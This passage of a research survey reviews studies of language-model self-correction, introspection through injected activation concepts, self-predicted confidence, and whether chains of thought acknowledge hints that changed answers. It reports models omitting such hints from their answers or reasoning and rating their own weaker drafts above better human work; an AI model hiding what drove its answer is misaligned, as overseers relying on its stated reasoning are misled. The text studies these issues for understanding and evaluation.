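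The method also misses corrections made before the first full answer. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and divide the result by 4. If it writes 308 for the product, rechecks it, corrects it to 408 and then gets 102, Kang and colleagues would count all of this as part of its first attempt. Their results therefore show that models seldom change a finished answer, but not how often reflective passages correct the steps leading to it.

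### Why training on reflective text still helps

Models improve when they train on text full of reflection, which is surprising if reflection after an answer changes so little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took solutions that stated the right answer more than six times and cut them off at different points, from the first statement of the answer to the sixth. They trained two models on the resulting sets, which all contained the same amount of text.

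Models trained on the most reflective set scored about 4.1 percentage points higher than those trained on the least reflective set. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and better reflection for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that the extra passages showed the models several ways to solve the same problem. Chi's pupils may have benefited similarly from explaining each line of a text to themselves.

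Training models on more examples of successful correction did not make them correct themselves more often. Kang and colleagues built five more training sets from about 6,000 problems, and varied the share of solutions, from none to all, that reached a wrong answer before a right one. After training, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time.

Rewarding models for correct answers had a similar effect. It improved the first answers of a 7-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points and those of a 32-billion-parameter model by 4.6 points. The contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

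### Do changes of strategy help?

In the "aha moment", the model switched from one approach to another, which goes beyond checking an answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such changes in over a million solutions. They trained small models on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles around a grid to free a car. They then used GPT-4o to find where a model both signalled that it was reconsidering and changed its strategy.

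One study found a change of strategy in only about 6.3% of the solutions it examined, and such changes did not become more common as training went on. The smallest model was right in 2.6% of the solutions where it changed strategy and in 16.4% of the rest.

That comparison is misleading, because it combines three very different tasks. More than four fifths of this model's changes of strategy came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved whether it changed strategy or not. The results for each task are more informative:

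| Task | Solutions with a change of strategy | Right, with a change | Right, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |

Crossword solutions that included a change of strategy had better results than those that didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared solutions to the same clue. In mathematics, the gap was 18 percentage points overall and about 8 when they compared solutions to the same problem.

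Even this smaller gap does not show that changing strategy does harm, because a model probably changes strategy more often when an attempt is going badly, and many of those attempts would have failed anyway. Research on children's private speech has the same problem, since children talk to themselves more on puzzles they find hard.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that changes of strategy are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a way for models to correct themselves. One of their findings supports this better than the accuracy figures do. If models changed strategy because they were uncertain, changes should be more common in solutions with high entropy, where the model was less sure of each next token. In mathematics they were less common. But entropy averaged over a whole solution could miss a brief moment of doubt, and Yan and colleagues did find slightly higher entropy just before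 reflective steps.

### Asking for a second attempt

The researchers had more success when they prompted the smallest model to try again, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The gain was larger when the first attempt had high entropy.

Of 320,000 pairs of attempts, the second fixed 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. The model therefore fixed about 23% of its wrong answers and also spoiled about 23% of its right ones. It came out ahead only because it had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. With the same rates, a model that was right 70% of the time would lose about 9 points:

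0.30 × 23.3 − 0.70 × 22.8 = −9.0

A stronger model would probably change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but the calculation shows why a large gain for a weak model may not carry over to a stronger one.

The gain was not just luck, since a second attempt no better than the first should have spoiled about as many answers as it fixed. But d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, like Kim and colleagues, did not test a neutral phrase, so the prompt may have helped simply by making the model work through the problem again.

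### "Wait" before and after the answer forms

Some of these disagreements may arise because the same words can serve different purposes. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) interrupted chains of thought at many points, made the model answer immediately and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer. When the final answer was correct, this probability had usually jumped instead of rising gradually.

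They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A rethink tends to extend the reasoning or try an alternative, while a recall mostly introduces a final check. Kang and colleagues studied passages that come after a model has stated a full answer, when the jump has probably already happened, so these would mostly be recalls. This could explain why so few of them changed anything.

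The researchers compared two 32-billion-parameter models built from the same base model. One had trained on about 800,000 examples of reasoning and the other, called s1.1, on about 1,000. Before the jump, s1.1 wrote "wait" about one and a half times as often as the other model. But the other model's "wait" was about four times as likely to be followed soon afterwards by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the right answer. s1.1 seems to have learned to write the word without learning when it was useful.

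Hwang and colleagues caution that these are correlations. They label each "wait" by its position, so a "wait" that had no effect still counts as a rethink if the jump comes later. They also suppressed the words that were more common in wrong solutions, including "wait", "alternatively" and "but". This lowered the better-trained model's accuracy from 81.0% to 77.3% but raised s1.1's slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. The drop suggests that such words contribute to a well-trained model's accuracy, as Kim and colleagues found when they banned expressions of doubt.

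### Finding the faulty step

To repair a long solution, a model also has to find where it went wrong. Earlier research by Tyen and colleagues suggested that this is the main obstacle, because models could often correct a mistake once someone showed them where it was, but could not find it themselves.

Samanta and colleagues made errors easier to find by having eight models write solutions as separate steps. When an answer was wrong, the model received a numbered list of its steps and had to name the first one that did not follow from the problem or the earlier steps. The software then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

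In one test, researchers told the models that an answer was wrong, so the models only had to find and fix the mistake. Each model saw the same solution both as numbered steps and as continuous text, where it had to quote the faulty part. The models corrected 34% more wrong solutions when the steps were numbered. Depending on the model, they went back far enough to remove the first mistake in 36% to 90% of cases with numbered steps, compared with 17% to 67% with continuous text. These percentages depend on the judgement of three Claude models, which all named the same step only 68% of the time.

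The wording of the solutions was the same, so the layout must have made mistakes easier to find. This fits Clark's suggestion that putting a thought into a fixed form makes it easier to return to and criticise. Here, though, the thoughts were already in sentences, and only the divisions between them changed.

Restarting from a point before the first mistake was 2.7 times as likely to lead to the right answer as restarting after it. Some of this difference may be due to easier problems, since a model that can spot a mistake in a solution can probably also solve the problem.

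The models did less well when they had to decide whether an answer was wrong. They flagged 75.7% of wrong answers but also 25.1% of right ones. They corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. By the earlier rule, a model with these rates becomes more accurate by reviewing its work only if fewer than about 73% of its initial answers are right.

Repeated reviews made the models seem worse at recognising right answers, partly because an answer leaves the process once a model accepts it. The right answers left in later rounds are therefore the ones that are hardest for the model to recognise.

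### Training a model to judge its own answers

Kang and colleagues found that training models on examples of correction did not teach them to correct themselves. Rewarding a model for judging its answers accurately may work better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen models write solutions and then classify each one as right or wrong. The training rewarded only correct verdicts, and half of the solutions were wrong, so a model could not do well by approving every solution.

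The researchers trained other copies of the models in the usual way, by rewarding correct solutions. Surprisingly, the two methods produced about equally good problem solvers on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Rewarded for solutions | Tokens per problem | Rewarded for verdicts | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
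| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

Models that learned to judge wrote much less. Chen and colleagues think this is because the models checked their work only when something seemed wrong. But the training might have favoured shorter text for some other reason, so a more direct test was needed.

In one test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge solutions wasn't told about the mistakes, but it reached the right answer more often than either the original model or a version rewarded for producing solutions. This is good evidence that the training helped it recover from errors, though it might sometimes have solved the problem from scratch without noticing the mistake.

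The models also became better at judging another model's solutions. Learning to judge raised the smallest model's accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%, while learning to solve problems barely changed it. Like Gemma's ability to reject wrong answers, the skill is therefore not specific to a model's own work. Learning to judge had a much smaller advantage in the largest of the three models, which scored 69.5% after learning to judge and 68.8% after learning to solve. Training on solutions might be enough to teach still larger models to judge, but Chen and colleagues did not test any.

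The two training results are compatible. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, a model could imitate the text of a correction without having to tell right answers from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues rewarded their model for making that distinction. The results suggest that a model learns more about catching errors from having its judgments graded than from copying the text of corrections.

### Frontier models reviewing their own work

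Most of these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. A stronger model has fewer mistakes to fix, so reviewing its answers improves accuracy only if it rarely changes right answers to wrong ones. For example, if a model is right 97% of the time and fixes 30% of its mistakes on review, reviewing every answer helps only if the model changes fewer than about 0.9% of its right answers to wrong ones. Review could still help a great deal on problems the model usually gets wrong.

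Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested whether frontier models can do its own employees' jobs, and the tests provide recent evidence about how these models review their work. In a first round in October, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

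In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

A model that rates its own draft above a better one is unlikely to improve it, however many times it writes "wait". This is a different problem from missing an error in a sum, because a draft can be free of errors and still be mediocre. The models may also have made many small corrections while writing their first drafts, which the result doesn't measure.

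A good explanation of a mistake does not show that a model has corrected it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* examined how six frontier models explained an error after making it, and found that the explanations did not always match the same models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions.

The models in Epoch's tests may have preferred their own drafts because they had written them or because they judged writing poorly. To find out which, researchers could have one model judge pairs of drafts, one by a second model and one by a person, without saying who wrote which. If it still chose the weaker drafts, the cause would be poor judgement, and the model would be unlikely to improve its own work by rereading it. If it chose well, researchers could replace the second model's drafts with the judging model's own and see whether its judgement got worse.

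## Whether models' statements about themselves depend on their internal states

A model that has just corrected 308 to 408 might write "I noticed that the total was too small." Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the model can observe its own processing. People often write such things after correcting a sum, so the model may have learned to write them from its training text. It could also reread its own "Wait, that can't be right" and infer that it had doubted the total, much as Carruthers thinks people interpret their inner speech. In either case, it would have made the same statement if its activations had carried no sign of doubt. To find out whether the statement depends on an internal state, researchers have to change that state without changing the preceding text and see whether the statement changes.

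### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria for a model's description of its own state:

1. Accuracy: the description is true. Models often fail this, for example by claiming knowledge they do not have.
2. Grounding: the description depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" only because its training taught it to.
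3. Internality: the state does not influence the description through text that the model has already written. A model that rereads its own strange replies and concludes that something is wrong with it does not meet this criterion.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its own state and does not merely turn an impulse into words.

To illustrate the last criterion, Lindsey imagines researchers who make a model more likely to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as most such answers do, and then says "love" because that word has become more likely. Its answer is true and depends on its internal state, but the model recognised nothing about itself before it said the word. This criterion is close to the strict definition of metacognition, and Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence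 that models meet it.

### Adding a concept and asking about it

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread". He subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing bread. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the pattern to the model's activations while it read the question and answered.

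A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, answered yes, named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. If it mentioned the concept first, for example by writing about bread, it might have inferred the injection from its own text. The question was also harder to answer correctly by accident than "What are you thinking about?", because an injection that made a model more likely to say "bread" would not obviously make it say "yes".

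Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best injection layer and strength. Anthropic's publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

These results are good evidence that the model can sometimes report an injection, but it usually failed even with the best settings. After an injection of "ocean", one reply read "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In successful replies, the model often added details about how the injection felt, but the experiment could not verify them.

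In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually answered that the word was an accident. If he had injected the concept "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it more often answered that the word was intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The model therefore seems to check the reply against stored activations from before the reply.

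This resembles the choice blindness experiments, in which experimenters handed people a photograph they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. People missed most of the swaps, whereas Opus 4.1 usually disowned the planted word. But a random word is easier to notice than a swap between two women's faces. The injection trials have no counterpart in those experiments, because the experimenters did not alter which face participants had preferred.

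### Replications in open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's first experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Among coherent replies, the share of injections detected ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% in Qwen3-235B and from 4.3% to 31.7% in Llama 405B, depending on the layer. Neither model gave a false alarm, but they were tested for this in only 30 and 50 trials, so the true false-alarm rate could be several per cent.

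The models named the right concept much less often, at most about 14% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong one, it said "apple" in 74.8% of cases, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it, and then guess.

The control questions suggest that part of the detection rate comes from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions. At many layers, Qwen answered yes just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection. Even in settings where it answered yes more often about itself, it also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections more often than it agreed with either of these suggestions, so the tendency to agree does not explain the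 whole effect.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that injections made a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, more likely to say yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift was almost identical for questions about the injection, with a correlation of 0.999, so this general bias toward yes explains all of the model's apparent ability to detect injections.

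Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and found no ability to report interventions. Over more than 78,000 measurements, their discrimination score was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Yet a simple classifier could tell from two models' activations whether there had been an intervention, with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the information was present in those models. A model trained on the task detected all 100 interventions in a test, with no false alarms. Another model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident in it after an intervention, with a discrimination score of 0.647, which suggests that a model's confidence may carry information that its answer does not.

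The prompt can also determine whether a model reports what it has detected. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during one part of a conversation and stopped before asking about them, so the model could detect an injection only from stored activations. When the prompt gave no further information, an injection raised the probability of a "yes" answer from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. In Llama 70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A detection rate from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model can detect.

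### Finding where the change was

Hahami and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could often identify which of several sentences they had altered, although its yes-or-no answers were useless. A general tendency to say yes cannot help a model choose the right sentence.

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturbed one of two sentences by setting random parts of the activations to zero or adding random noise. This introduced no concept that could influence the model's words. When asked which sentence was about animals, for example, instead of which was disturbed, the models still answered correctly at moderate levels of disturbance, so they were not just picking the disturbed sentence whatever the question.

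Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, and Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used similar tasks:

| Study | What the model had to find | Correct answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues | One sentence in ten | up to 88% | 10% |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | One sentence in two | about 80% to 100% | 50% |
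| Rubin and colleagues | One sentence in nine | up to 89.6% | 11% |
| Zou and colleagues | One token in ten | 44% to 66% | 10% |

The models that Zou and colleagues tested could also answer "none". They did so 63% to 89% of the time when there was no injection, so they gave many more false alarms than Claude.

These tests show that a model's answer can depend on its internal state, but the task may be easier than it looks. Rubin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from a model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than guesses. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier scored 37.2%. An injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network, and a model could learn to report that trace without having access to much else about its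 internal state.

### How an injection leads to a report

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. They used software that breaks activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable topic or kind of phrase. Certain features in the later layers make the model answer "no" by default. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, which suppress the later ones, and if the suppression is strong enough, the model says "yes". To test this, the researchers returned the features behind "no" to their normal levels during injections, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended mostly on other parts of the model.

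Zou and colleagues similarly found that whether a model reports a change and where it says the change is depend partly on different components. In three smaller models, a group of 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, influenced whether the model gave a position or answered "none". One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers reset the 32 heads to their state without an injection, the model tended to answer "none" even if the later heads still carried the location. A denial is therefore poor evidence that a model has no information about the change.

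Training after a model has learned to predict text can make its reports more reliable. Before this training, the Gemma model claimed to detect an injection on 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as on trials with one. Macar and colleagues tested another model, OLMo, at each stage of its training. Training it to imitate good answers did not help it distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, but training it on pairs of better and worse answers did, and brought false alarms close to zero.

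Training can also suppress correct reports. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states.

Models need less training to find an altered sentence. The model that scored 89.6% in Rubin and colleagues' study had not gone through these later stages of training. Learning to predict text may be enough for a model to use the trace of an injection, and later training may mainly teach it when to say yes or no.

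### A correct report by another route

In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) warn that an intervention can cause both an internal state and a correct report of it without the state causing the report, which they call causal bypassing. For example, injecting the concept of bread may make a model represent bread and separately make it more likely to output the word "bread". The model would then name the right concept without having recognised it.

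Morris and Plunkett consider detecting an injection better evidence than naming the injected concept, because the pattern for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection. They later added that detection might have the same problem as naming. In Llama 3.1 8B, injections directly increased the probability of "yes", which shows how this can happen.

This is less likely to explain detection in Gemma. Macar and colleagues injected the difference between two concepts, then its opposite. For concepts the model usually detected, both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. If detection depended only on pushing the model's activations in one particular direction, two opposite injections could not both have triggered it.

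### Does the model only notice that something is unusual?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that a model could succeed in Lindsey's experiment by reporting anything unusual, because the only unusual trials were those with an injection. The researchers therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection on these trials too. When the researchers added a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection.

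Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internally caused change is introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria, even if the model detects the change as an anomaly. This is a good reply to the claim that such reports depend only on the input, because the text in their task was the same with or without an injection and so could not have revealed whether there was one. An odd prompt also changes a model's activations, so a model that calls its state unusual may be right about the state but wrong about the cause.

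However, the reply does not show that the model represents the state as its own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* gives the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds some limit. Its reports could be accurate and depend on its internal state, but few people would say it was thinking about itself.

Work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggests that a model may have more specific information about an injected concept than a general signal that something is unusual. They could often identify which of nine concepts they had injected earlier by reading a late layer of their Qwen model, although they never recovered "cats" or "bread". In a reply to the sceptical post *Introspection or entropy*, one of the researchers argued that neither a bias towards answering yes nor general uncertainty could explain this. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may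 simply have made the concept's name more likely, which would be another case of causal bypassing.

A general alarm could still be useful, since it might make a model recheck its work. But these experiments disturbed models artificially and do not show that a model can report an ordinary doubt about its own reasoning.

### Confidence in oneself and in others

A model can also describe itself correctly by working out something that any other model could have worked out. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* says that a model has privileged access to itself only if it describes itself better than another model with the same resources and information would.

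Some apparent successes fail this test. In earlier research, models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that simple classifiers given only the input words predicted these labels about as well. It also reports that when the labels were no longer connected to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label.

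Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, applied a similar test to confidence. They asked 20 models to predict whether they could answer questions from six collections, then compared the models in pairs. Suppose Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't. If these predictions reflect each model's own abilities, the model that predicted success should tend to do better on such questions.

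The relationship was very weak, averaging 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Among pairs with similar overall accuracy, it disappeared in every collection except a set of mathematics problems, where it averaged 0.072. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about what was hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes, so a model's confidence described another model's performance about as well as it described its own.

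The exception in mathematics came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. These reasoning models often solved a problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, because the model is using the ability it is supposed to assess. But it suggests that writing out its work can give a model information about its chances of success that it doesn't otherwise express.

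They also asked some models about each question 20 times and compared three ways of predicting whether the model's answer would be right. The table gives discrimination scores:

| Questions | Model | Its own predictions | Average prediction of all models | Classifier reading the question and its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
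| Many subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The average of all the models' predictions usually predicted a model's success better than the model's own prediction did. But averaging has an advantage over any single model because it cancels out different models' mistakes, so the comparison between pairs of models is better evidence against privileged access.

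The classifier used simple features of the text the model wrote while judging its chances, such as length and words like "maybe" and "wait". In four of the seven rows, it did better than the model's own predictions. Some of the models' reasoning therefore contained useful signs of uncertainty that their final yes-or-no answers did not reflect.

The main experiment used a single yes or no for each question, which could have hidden small differences in confidence. In earlier experiments, models' probabilities and activations contained more information about accuracy than their stated confidence did. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model's yes-or-no predictions contain little knowledge specific to that model, but not that its activations contain none.

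Nisbett and Wilson ran a comparable test with people. In one study, outside observers guessed which word lists would influence participants' answers. The guesses closely matched what the participants believed had influenced them, but not the words' actual effects. That study was about the causes of answers rather than the ability to give them, but in both cases self-reports had little or no advantage over an outsider's judgement.

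### Whether a chain of thought names what changed the answer

Researchers can also test whether models report what influenced their answers. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that someone believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes 41,832 such runs with 12 open reasoning models. On average, hints changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of a model's answers to the suggested one. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that invited them to agree with someone's opinion, but 35.5% of another type.

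*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the chain of thought with the answer that users see, in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In about two thirds of cases, the answer did not mention the hint. The chain of thought mentioned it in 87.8% of cases, but this figure comes from a keyword search, which would count a model that wrote "the note says B, but I'll ignore it" and then chose B anyway. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how often models wrote in their chain of thought that the hint had influenced them.

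Mentioning the hint is also weak evidence that a model has observed its own decision, because any reader can see the hint in the prompt. To test Lindsey's second criterion, researchers could leave the hint in place but block its effect inside the model. If the model still wrote that the hint had changed its answer, its explanation would not depend on whether the hint had done so.

In the experiment with nylon stockings, the researchers also knew of an influence and checked whether people named it. None of the shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings, so the models seem to do better. But most hints are written statements about the answer, whereas the shoppers had little reason to think about position. The researchers also asked the shoppers to explain their choices, while a chain of thought is not a reply to such a question. A closer comparison would use the one type of hint in *Lie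 to Me* that only changed the order of the options, and would ask the models afterwards why they chose their answer.
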